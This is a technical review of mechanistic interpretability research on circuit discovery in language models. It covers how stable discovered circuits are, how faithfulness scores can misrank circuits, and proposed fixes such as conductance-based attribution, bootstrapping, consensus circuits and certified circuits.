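The researchers also swapped activations in the intact models. They ran a prompt from one band, replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from another band's prompt, and checked whether the model gave the second prompt's answer. Models above 70M parameters did so in about 96–99% of cases. Success rates for swaps within a band differed from these by at most 0.4 percentage points.

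This is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers made each swap at the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Only the readout follows that layer, so the model must give whatever answer it would have given to the second prompt, no matter how it computed that answer. In the two largest models, only two layers followed the swap. The swaps show that all bands encode the finished answer in a compatible form, but they hardly test how the models compute it. Swapping the output of the previous-token heads would be more informative.

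The models do process rare words differently in one respect. Their predictions settle on the answer later, about 78–90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61–72% for common words. The extracted circuits show the same delay. The cause of the delay is unknown, though late MLPs contribute slightly more to the answer for rare words.

### Can the tests detect two real mechanisms?

Finding no difference means little if the tests could not have detected one. The copying task itself had no second mechanism on which to check the tests. When the researchers put the target before the five words instead of after them, Pythia-160M solved none of the prompts and usually gave the word that followed the first group.

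They therefore trained ten small transformers on a task in which a cue at the start of each prompt determined which of two rules applied. Under one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the answer in a fixed table memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads after the first layer broke only the copying, and disabling the MLPs in those later layers broke only the lookup.

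ACDC and the transfer tests distinguished the rules in all six cases. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between draws. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and their accuracy fell to 58% on the other rule's prompts.

The control shows that the method can detect a large difference, since one rule depends on attention and the other on MLPs. The researchers excluded the seventh model, a harder case because its lookup also used attention. Two mechanisms in a pretrained language model might also share parts, and the control doesn't show that the tests would tell them apart.

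The transfer test also has limited power. It had a nominal 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3–2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, but this calculation treats 15 comparisons from only three draws as independent. The test also can't detect every kind of difference. ACDC keeps or drops an edge at all token positions together, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions. They could also use different signals on the same edge.

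### The same tests on verb agreement

The researchers repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, using another 75 circuits. In a prompt such as "The curtains near the scaffold", the model must prefer "are" to "is". They compared three bands with matched word lengths.

Average overlap between bands ranged from 0.54 in Pythia-1.4B to 0.84 in Pythia-70M, similar to the overlap between draws of the same band. Transfer efficiency was 94–99%. A circuit's advantage on its own band was at most 1.9 percentage points and was significant only in Pythia-410M. This time the researchers kept, for each draw, only the edges found in at least three of the five conditions. These sets had 28–367 edges and recovered 99.6–103.8% of the original circuits' accuracy on average.

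Low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger on this task, and in four of the five models they transferred worse than high-frequency circuits. The asymmetry on the copying task is therefore not a general effect of word frequency. The researchers did not repeat the activation swaps or the EAP-IG comparison.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

The evaluation method can hide differences between circuits. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the chosen edges, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one chosen edge. A head in the first layer of Pythia-1.4B has 392 outgoing edges, so choosing one of them would keep all 392 under source-level evaluation.

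The universal core's accuracy is much higher at source level.

| Model | Edge-level | Source-level | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 29.5% | 51.3% | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 61.8% | 95.4% | 34 |
| Pythia-410M | 51.4% | 98.9% | 48 |
| Pythia-1B | 41.7% | 99.1% | 57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12.4% | 97.4% | 85 |

A source-level test could therefore make the universal core of Pythia-1.4B look sufficient even though it lacks most of the connections it needs. The 85-point gap applies to this core, not to the complete circuits, which are 87.9% accurate at edge level.

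The study recommends treating source-level scores as an upper limit. They aren't always one, because the additional edges can lower the score as well as raise it, as Miller and colleagues found with the manual IOI circuit.

### The opposite result on IOI

Mahale concluded that the circuits in his multiverse of IOI analyses were not functionally interchangeable. For each pair of circuits, he compared which prompts they got right and wrong. They agreed on 60% of prompts. He then calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

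κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.015 overall and between 0.016 and 0.047 when Mahale compared circuits of the same size.

He presents this as an answer to phantom specialisation, because circuits that do the same thing should fail on the same prompts. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also reports kappa, which was 0.15–0.27 for circuits from different frequency bands and near zero for circuits from the same band, even though the same-band circuits transferred almost perfectly. So kappa can be near zero even when there is the kind of evidence that led that study to infer a single mechanism.

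Kappa is hard to interpret for accurate circuits because it depends on a few errors. If two circuits each solve 95 of 100 prompts and have no errors in common, they agree on 90 prompts and kappa is −0.05. If they share one error, they agree on 92 and kappa rises to 0.16. If one circuit makes no errors and the other makes some, kappa is zero.

Comparing errors is also uninformative for circuits that barely work. A third of Mahale's circuits have only 10 edges, and accuracy at the low end of the size range was 51%, about what guessing between two names would give. Errors from guessing should be unrelated whether or not the model has one mechanism.

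Kappa also requires that both circuits be tested on the same prompts. In Mahale's grid, the seed determines which prompts are sampled. If he compared verdicts across seeds without a common test set, the errors could not match and kappa would be close to zero by construction. Different test prompts might also explain a result in the frequency study, where circuits from the same band came from different draws and had a lower kappa than circuits from different bands.

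The frequency study changed the inputs and kept the method, metric, ablation and threshold fixed within each model, while Mahale varied the metric, the ablation and other settings. Some of Mahale's circuits may compute different things because they were selected by different criteria. A fairer comparison would select accurate circuits of similar size, run them on the same prompts under the same ablation, and correlate their logit differences across all of the prompts, including those that both circuits get right.

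### One mechanism, several, or an artefact?

Circuits that look different may be incomplete descriptions of the same mechanism. The frequency study supports this view for copying and, with fewer tests, for verb agreement. Its researchers say their results directly support the claims that extraction is unstable and that subgraphs are not unique, but do not settle whether a model has several independent pathways.

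Another view is that one model has several mechanisms for a task, which could serve different inputs, as Rai and colleagues suggest. In their entity binding experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the overlap between circuits was 0.60–0.76 for questions about neighbouring positions in the list but 0.41 for the first and eighth, and transfer also weakened with distance. Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that several mechanisms are active on the same input, but they did not swap activations between their low-overlap circuits. They also looked for a core only among edges found in all 20 runs. In the frequency study, the equivalent core did badly in large models, while edges found in most circuits did well, so it would be useful to test the edges found in at least 10 of the 20 IOI circuits.

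Circuits could also be partly artefacts of discovery. Their connections would be real but would produce the behaviour only when the rest of the model is ablated. The three-edge IOI circuit may be an example. Different views can be right for different circuits, and the views predict different results for two accurate circuits, A and B.

| Test | One mechanism | Several independent mechanisms | A is an artefact |
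|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the signals on A's edges in isolation and in the intact model | Similar | Similar | Different |
| Remove A from the intact model | The behaviour fails | B maintains the behaviour | Little changes, apart from general damage |
| Move an intermediate result from A into B | B's answer changes to match | B cannot use it | No clear prediction |

For IOI, the intermediate result could be which name occurs twice. A researcher would run circuit A on a prompt that repeats "John" and circuit B on one that repeats "Mary", then move the output of an S-inhibition head from A into B. If B uses the same information in the same form, its answer should switch from "John" to "Mary". The head must belong to both circuits, and the swap must happen before the answer has formed, because a later swap would change the answer whatever mechanism B used.

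Removal and swap tests can lead to different conclusions. P₁Q₁ and P₂Q₂ would pass a swap test because they run the same algorithm, which suggests they are one mechanism, but each would also keep working if the other were removed, which suggests they are two. The answer depends on whether "mechanism" means an algorithm or the particular parts that carry it out.

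## Can a faithfulness score pick the better of two circuits?

When discovery returns several circuits for one task, researchers usually keep the one with the best faithfulness score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size and found that the worse circuit often got the better score.

### Misranking

Geng and colleagues measure every circuit C in two ways:

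F(C) = −(average KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts),

Q(C) = share of answers that match the full model's on 100 other prompts.

The faithfulness score, F, is calculated with resampled, mean or zero replacement values. Q, the standard for judging F, always uses resampled values, taken from three different corrupted prompts for each clean prompt. On the greater-than task, Q instead counts any valid year as correct.

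The score misranks circuits B and W, which have the same size, if

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

B then matches the model's answers more often, but a researcher who trusted the score would keep W. The difference Q(B) − Q(W) is the behavioural loss from that choice.

### Edited circuits

Geng and colleagues tested the score on existing circuits, without a discovery algorithm. Four came from published studies of IOI, greater-than, docstring and a task in which GPT-2 small completes acronyms. Ten came from InterpBench, a benchmark of small models built around known mechanisms. They replaced from one to 75% of each circuit's components with random ones from outside the circuit, keeping its size constant. On IOI, average agreement with the model fell from 99% with one edge replaced to 48% with 75% of edges replaced.

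The table gives the share of pairs of edited circuits that the KL score misranked.

| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Resampling ranks most of these pairs correctly. Ranking is easier when one circuit is nearly intact and the other has lost most of its edges. Zero ablation ranks fewer than half of the greater-than pairs correctly, and the pairs it misranks have an average loss of 25.5 percentage points.

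### Discovered circuits

Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods on all 14 tasks with 30 seeds each, for 1,680 runs in total. The methods were EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a form of mask learning. Every run returned a circuit the same size as the task's existing one. The table covers the four language-model tasks and compares circuits from the same method. The figures in brackets are the average loss for misranked pairs, in percentage points.

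| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

These rates include pairs with equal Q, which no score can misrank. Without those ties, 4,494 pairs remain, and the score misranks 21% of them with resampling, 33% with mean ablation and 49% with zero ablation. Zero ablation is no better than chance at choosing between two circuits from the same method. Mean ablation can be worse than chance, as with the IOI circuits from EAP-IG, where it misranked 271 of 435 pairs.

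Changing the metric doesn't fix the misranking. Under resampling, the misranking rate was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference. Across the three ablations, all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons and the better circuit higher in 5,220. In 144 of the 1,354, the circuit ranked higher was at least five percentage points worse. When all three metrics gave the same ranking, it was therefore wrong about 21% of the time, compared with 34% for KL divergence alone on pairs without ties.

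On the InterpBench tasks, the score misranked 8.7% of circuit pairs under resampling ablation and 28.9% under zero ablation. Geng and colleagues warn against attributing the lower rates to the artificial models, because the tasks also produced different sets of circuits and more ties.

### Is the "better" circuit really better?

Most of the losses under resampling are small, with a median of 0.67 percentage points. On IOI, greater-than and docstring, where each test covers 300 answers, that is a difference of two answers. If two circuits each had a true agreement rate of 98% and made independent errors, chance would typically produce a difference of about 1.1 points, so some of the "worse" circuits may be as good as their rivals, or better. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs have a loss of five points or more. With zeros, 506 of 2,192 do, and sampling noise can't easily explain losses that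 large.

Some reversals also occur because KL divergence and answer agreement measure different things. Here is an invented example with two possible answers.

| | P(Mary) | P(John) | Answer | KL from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.55 | 0.45 | Mary | 0 |
| Circuit A | 0.95 | 0.05 | Mary | 0.69 |
| Circuit B | 0.49 | 0.51 | John | 0.01 |

Circuit A gives the model's answer but misses its uncertainty, while circuit B reproduces the uncertainty almost exactly but gives the other answer. KL divergence ranks B higher. This is a misranking under the definition, although many researchers would consider B the better description of the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two criteria can conflict, and argue that what matters is how much behaviour is lost in practice.

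The higher rates under mean and zero ablation are partly a result of the test's design. Q uses resampled values, so a score that also uses them has an advantage. If Geng and colleagues had defined Q with zeros, resampling might have looked like the unreliable ablation. If the ablation is part of the task, as Miller and colleagues argue, both scores may be correct.

Q does not identify the true mechanism either. EAP-IG's circuits had a higher average Q than the known circuit on nine of the ten InterpBench tasks and tied with it on the tenth. On docstring, the published circuit matches the model's answer only 34% of the time, and each discovery method averages between 28% and 37%, so comparing scores there means choosing among poor circuits. Geng and colleagues say their results concern behaviour and do not establish which circuit contains the real mechanism.

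### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablation replaces the signals that a circuit's components receive from outside the circuit, so the components may compute something they wouldn't compute in the intact model. A circuit scores well if it happens to work with the replacements and poorly if it depends on one of the missing signals.

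To test this explanation, they put some of the original signals back. They chose 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least 0.5 points. In 53 of them both circuits came from a discovery method, and in the other 47 one was the existing circuit for the task. The KL score had to misrank each pair on both the validation and the held-out prompts. Half of the cases came from resampling, a quarter from means and a quarter from zeros. The procedure for each pair was:

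1. Group the connections that at least one of the two circuits leaves out by the component that receives them.
2. Pick a random 80% of the groups. Wherever a circuit leaves out one of these connections, give it the signal from the intact model on the same prompt. Keep the original replacement values everywhere else.
3. Check whether the KL score now favours the circuit with the higher original Q. Try ten random selections, then repeat with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, where possible choosing from within a selection that worked.
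4. Test every successful selection on the held-out prompts.

In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. Restoring 80% of the groups did so in 92 cases, and restoring 5% did so in 60. A typical successful selection at 5% restored 17 connections into a single component.

The test on new prompts makes it unlikely that the search merely fitted the validation set. Even when Geng and colleagues counted only the first successful selection at each level, 95 cases passed. But each case had up to 50 attempts, and they ran no matched random controls. They also didn't apply the procedure to pairs that the score had ranked correctly. If restoring a few signals reverses those rankings just as often, the experiment shows that rankings of similar circuits are easy to reverse, but not that restoration corrects them.

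The explanation is also incomplete for the resampling cases, although restoration reversed 49 of the 50. Q also comes from circuits with resampled inputs, so the "better" circuit was judged better in an equally distorted context. After restoration, Geng and colleagues compared the new KL score with the old Q. They did not recalculate Q because they wanted to know only whether the KL score would change. They also caution that a restored signal may give a circuit information that it could not compute itself, so they don't propose restoration as a new way to score circuits.

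### Hypothesis tests for a single circuit

Other tests ask whether one circuit meets a fixed standard. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict ones:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts. The circuit fails if its share is clearly outside the range from 40% to 60%.
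- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should change the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and then delete edges from them.

They applied the tests to two compiled programs and four published circuits.

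| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Disputed |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues report in their main results that the docstring circuit passes the minimality test, but they write in the appendix that only the induction and compiled circuits pass, and that fewer than half of the docstring edges stand out from irrelevant ones. They could delete about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit without making either circuit less faithful.

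The equivalence test ignores the size of the difference between circuit and model, so failing it is less serious than it sounds. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 too low on every prompt would fail. The IOI circuit beat the model on 24% of prompts and the induction circuit on 3%, but these figures don't measure how far either fell short. The independence test can be too lenient, because a circuit passes if the test finds no relationship. That is more likely with little data, and the induction dataset has only 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real difference.

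They also proposed easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The published IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four published circuits did more damage than removing an equally large random set of edges from outside it. But under resampling, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit also did more damage than removing the whole model, so damage alone is a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

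*MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, still uses similar checks. Removing a circuit must destroy the behaviour, and a random circuit of the same size must be unfaithful. The paper also measures how much of the published circuit the agent recovered. Such checks can rule out a bad circuit but can't always show which of two good ones is better. For example, both of Chen and colleagues' low-overlap IOI circuits would pass the removal check.

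Work on minimality has become stricter. Shi and colleagues remove one edge at a time, so their test can miss a pair of edges whose effects cancel. Hadad and colleagues' strictest standard, cardinal minimality, requires that no faithful circuit have fewer parts. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) retrains a model to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. This left 19 circuits small enough to test every subset of their edges, 5,952 in all. These tests determine whether each circuit can be reduced further, but only for the retrained model.

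### Inputs on which a circuit fails

An average score can also hide prompts on which a circuit behaves very differently from the model. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such prompts by calculating the KL divergence for a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts per task. The table shows the results when corrupted prompts are matched to clean ones as in the original datasets.

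| Published circuit | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The greater-than circuit holds up well, and its most likely completions are valid years even on its ten worst pairs. The IOI circuit fails badly on some ordinary sentences. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model's top answer is "Stephen", but the circuit's is "Jacob", with a logit more than six points above that of the next-highest token.

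Many of the worst IOI prompts mention a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. However, the dataset has only eight objects, and the worst cases also include a basketball. The corrupted prompt may explain some of these cases. In the necklace example, it also contains "Jacob", so the replacement activations may promote the wrong name.

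The search samples prompts at random, so the true worst case could be worse than any it finds. But the samples can be used to bound percentiles statistically. With 1,049 independent samples, for example, a researcher can calculate a value that has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso hoped that discovery algorithms would eventually use such failures to find better circuits. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tried something close to this. They took prompts that the full model gets wrong and checked whether a circuit gives the same wrong answer. With mean ablation on IOI, the manual circuit and three automated ones matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. The circuit that reproduced the most errors had 6,498 edges, a fifth of the graph.

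Overall agreement can't show whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes, because GPT-2 small rarely gets IOI wrong. In one test set it made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts. A circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of the prompts without reproducing any of its errors. Geng and colleagues calculate Q from 100 prompts, which would contain about one error at that rate, so Q hardly tests whether an IOI circuit explains the model's mistakes.

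The model often makes errors when it barely prefers one answer, and a small disturbance can change such an answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by similar margins. The gap between errors and correct answers shrank or disappeared in several settings with multiple-choice science questions, but some gap remained for every IOI circuit they tested.

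When errors were given half of the total weight in an ACDC search, the circuit reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position to the manual circuit worked better. It raised the share of errors reproduced in the large test set from 14.2% to 75.1%, and agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind and shifting the output towards the wrong name both recovered fewer errors, which suggests that the manual circuit had left out heads that help cause the mistakes.

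## What makes a discovered circuit more stable, and what should be reported?

Researchers often can't use a faithfulness score to choose between two good circuits, so it would help if discovery returned the same circuit more often. They have tried better edge scores, votes over repeated runs, and formal proofs. Some methods remove a single choice. Spectral Circuit Analysis avoids corrupted prompts, and optimal ablation avoids arbitrary replacement values. A gain in stability means little unless the circuits also remain faithful, because a method that returned the same 200 edges for every task would have perfect overlap.

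### Better edge scores

EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. CEAP (conductance-based EAP), the alternative from Wu and colleagues, multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation on that step. With K steps, the two scores are

integrated gradients = (a_K − a_0) × (1/K) Σ g_k,

conductance = Σ g_k (a_(k+1) − a_k),

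where a_k is the activation at step k, g_k is the gradient of the metric with respect to it, and both sums run from k = 0 to K − 1. The scores are equal if the activation changes by the same amount on every step.

In the proof that integrated gradients can rank edges wrongly, the output is the sum of two branches, A and B, and the input x moves from 0 to 3. The slope is the change in the output per unit change in the branch's signal.

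| Stretch of x | Change in A | Slope for A | Change in B | Slope for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Whole path | 5/3 | 2/3 on average | 3 | 1/3 on average |

Returning A to its starting value would change the output by 2/3, and doing the same to B would change it by 1, so B matters more. Conductance gives exactly these two numbers. Integrated gradients give A a score of 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 and B a score of 3 × 1/3 = 1, which puts A first. The error arises because A moves most on the middle stretch, where it has no effect on the output. (The published proof prints the scores as 10/3 and 3, which omits a factor of 1/3 but leaves the order the same.)

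Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks branches correctly when the output is their sum. To measure stability, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, usually one template at a time. They did this for three tasks in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, though they plot the gain without giving an overall figure. Both methods used 200 steps, so the comparison doesn't show whether CEAP has an advantage with the five steps that Hanna and colleagues use.

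The theorem doesn't fully explain the gain in stability, because an error like the one in the example would recur in every sample. Integrated gradients may be less stable because they include gradients from stretches where the activation barely moves, which could add noise. CEAP was not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because ablating the excluded edges takes the model off the path along which either method calculated its scores. CEAP also doesn't remove the differences between templates.

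Measuring edge effects exactly would remove the error that comes from estimating them with gradients. Méloux and colleagues count two forward passes per edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million passes for GPT-2 small with 100 prompts. Measuring only the 400 edges nearest the cut-off, whose membership in the circuit is most in doubt, would take 80,000 passes.

### Bootstrapped edge selection

Nikankin and colleagues use repeated scoring to filter out unreliable edges. They draw ten datasets from the original prompts with replacement, run EAP-IG on each, and calculate an interval for every edge:

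μ ± 1.96 σ/√10,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its ten scores. An edge with a positive mean remains eligible only if its whole interval lies above a fixed threshold, and an edge with a negative mean only if its interval lies below one. The mean then serves as the edge's score.

On the validation prompts, the filter improved CPR, which is higher for circuits that support the right answer, for all six combinations of model and task. It worsened CMD, which measures distance from the full model's behaviour, for four of the six. On the test prompts, combining the filter with integer programming improved CPR for four combinations and lowered it for two. For IOI in GPT-2 small, CPR rose only from 2.490 to 2.506. The experiments did not measure whether the filter makes circuits overlap more.

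The interval is also too narrow to show how much an edge's score would vary with new prompts. The standard deviation of the ten bootstrap scores already estimates the standard error of the average, so dividing it by √10 understates the uncertainty by a factor of about 3.2. Suppose the average μ and standard deviation σ are both 0.010. The published interval runs from 0.004 to 0.016 and excludes zero. Without the division, it would run from −0.010 to 0.030 and include zero. Adding more resamples would keep shrinking the published interval, even with no new prompts.

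Even a correct interval around zero would only help determine the sign of an edge's effect. An edge can have a reliably positive effect and still move in and out of the circuit because its score is close to the cutoff, the 200th-highest score.

### Keeping the edges that recur

Consensus methods accept that runs differ and keep what they have in common. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for attribution graphs, which show how strongly learned features inside a model affect one another and the output on a single prompt. CIRCUS prunes one such graph with B different pairs of thresholds, one for nodes and one for edges, and gives each edge the score

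s(e) = (number of pruned graphs that contain e) / B.

Edges with a score of 1 form the core. Edges that score at least 0.5 but less than 1 are contingent, and CIRCUS treats the rest as noise.

If the thresholds simply ran from strict to loose, each pruned graph would lie inside the next, and the core would just be the smallest graph. Parekh avoids this by pairing strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds, and loose node thresholds with strict edge thresholds. With nine such pairs, the average overlap between two pruned graphs was about a third, and the core matched one of the pruned graphs on only 8 of 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and none of 20 in Llama-3.2-1B.

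The conference abstract of *CIRCUS* reports that the core is 28 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs and keeps 86% of the full graph's influence. The longer version gives a size ratio of about 40 and retained influence of 81% for Gemma and 89% for Llama. It defines influence as the sum of absolute edge weights and calls it a structural proxy, not a causal measure.

These percentages are hard to interpret. In one analysis, the core keeps 78% of the influence and the contingent edges carry 45%. The two sets share no edges and the figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of the same total. An activation patching test on 20 prompts is better evidence. Parekh replaced the activations of the core's nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8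 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes in the union.

CIRCUS adds only 5.5% to the running time because it prunes a graph that already exists. But it varies just the thresholds, so an edge can remain after every pruning and still be absent from the graph for a reworded prompt.

A simpler rule, which works with any discovery method, is to repeat the run on new samples or seeds and keep the edges found in most of the circuits. On the copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a circuit of the edges found in at least three of five conditions recovered nearly all the accuracy, but a circuit of only the edges found in all five did poorly in the larger models. The researcher still has to test the resulting circuit, because edges that often appear in good circuits may not form a good circuit together.

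Both rules fail when the alternative circuits share no edges. Suppose a model has two such routes, each with 100 edges, and each run returns one of them. If 11 of 20 runs return route A and 9 return route B, requiring an edge to appear in every run leaves no edges. A majority rule returns only route A, but another 20 runs might return B more often. With three equally common routes, a majority rule could also return no edges. In the two-route case, the average overlap between pairs of circuits is 0.48, although each pair has an overlap of either 0 or 1.

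It therefore helps to look at the distribution of overlaps between runs before taking a consensus. Méloux and colleagues found that this distribution sometimes had several peaks in GPT-2 small. This could mean that the runs form distinct groups, though they caution that a few borderline edges could also cause it. If the groups are clear, a separate consensus circuit for each loses less information than a single one for all runs.

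### A vote with a guarantee

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use the vote to give a guarantee about changes to the dataset. They make 1,000 reduced datasets by deleting each prompt with probability p, then run discovery on each. The method certifies an edge as part of the circuit if its estimated chance of inclusion is reliably above a threshold τ, and as outside the circuit if its estimated chance of exclusion is. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the edge out.

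The guarantee covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

The formula follows from how rarely an edited prompt is present. All r edited prompts are deleted with probability p^r, and the edit then makes no difference. Edits can therefore change an edge's share of the vote by at most 1 − p^r. An edge that starts above τ keeps a majority if

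τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 0.5.

The settings for image models, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, give r = 1. Raising r to 5 at the same τ would require deleting about 89% of the prompts each time, so the method needs a large dataset.

The formula guarantees only that a certified decision keeps a majority of the votes after the edits, although Anani and colleagues state that the decision itself stays the same. Suppose discovery always keeps an edge unless one odd prompt is present, so the edge gets every vote when the dataset lacks that prompt. If a researcher then adds the prompt, each reduced dataset omits it with probability 0.6, so the edge gets about 60% of the votes. That is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so the method abstains.

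In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits used fewer edges than those from EAP-IG. On IOI, EAP-IG needed 30% of the edges to reach its best accuracy, 100%, and the certified circuit matched that accuracy with 12.9%. On greater-than, the certified circuit used 1% of the edges, compared with 4% for EAP-IG. Anani and colleagues tuned p and τ for each task and reported the best configuration, so the savings may be smaller with settings chosen in advance. The certified IOI circuit still has about 4,200 edges.

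Running discovery 1,000 times took only about 2.4 times as long as running it once, because the software stores results and reuses them. Repeating ACDC would probably take far longer, since each of its deletions depends on the earlier ones. The guarantee covers a few edited prompts, but not a new metric, ablation or set of templates.

### Proofs about a circuit's behaviour

Hadad and colleagues prove that a given circuit stays close to the model, rather than that discovery would return it again. They certify two properties:

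- **Input robustness:** for every input z in a continuous region around the chosen examples, the circuit's output differs from the model's by at most δ, with fixed values in place of everything outside the circuit.
- **Patching robustness:** on the chosen examples, the difference stays within δ for every set of replacement values that inputs from a continuous region could produce.

To check these properties, they join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network. A verification program then calculates bounds on the difference between the two outputs over the whole region, so the result doesn't depend on a sample of points.

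They tested the method on small image classifiers, with neurons or filters as the circuit's parts. The table compares certified circuits with ones found by checking sampled inputs. Robustness is the share of circuits that stayed within δ over the whole input region.

| Dataset | Sampled: parts | Sampled: time | Sampled: robustness | Certified: parts | Certified: time | Certified: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
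| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.5 | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s | 100% |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s | 100% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s | 100% |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s | 100% |

Certification adds only a few parts to a circuit but takes thousands of times as long. Certifying patching robustness took up to an hour and a half. Only 33–63% of the circuits found by patching with zeros or means passed the same robustness test.

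The proofs also cover minimality, from cardinal minimality down to quasi-minimality, which requires only that the circuit contain at least one part whose removal breaks it. A binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit with few checks. Certifying both kinds of robustness together can make faithfulness monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit keeps it faithful. This prevents greedy pruning from failing when parts cancel each other out. It requires the replacement region to include the input region and to allow any mixture of its activations.

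Current verification programs can't handle state-of-the-art models. The input region would also need a new definition for language, since almost all points in a continuous region around token embeddings correspond to no text. A circuit that is proven minimal may still not be unique. In the Boolean network with duplicate units, P₁Q₁ and P₂Q₂ both give the right answer for every input with the fewest possible parts.

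### Three sets of advice on reporting

| Source | What to report | What this helps to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | The exact ablation procedure, the intended task, and average and worst-case performance | Circuits that answer different questions, and failures hidden by an average |
| Méloux and colleagues | Overlap and variation in error over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and sensitivity to settings and corruption strength | Sampling noise and results that depend on one setting |
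| Mahale | The share of defensible analyses that support the claim, and how many analyses produced no result | Conflicting claims from reasonable settings |

Miller and colleagues also advise matching the test to the circuit, by ablating edges if the circuit consists of edges and ablating at particular token positions if the circuit specifies them.

Méloux and colleagues suggest a mean bootstrap overlap above 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their own bootstrap circuits had an average overlap of only 0.561. A circuit can fall below this threshold because of edges that hardly matter.

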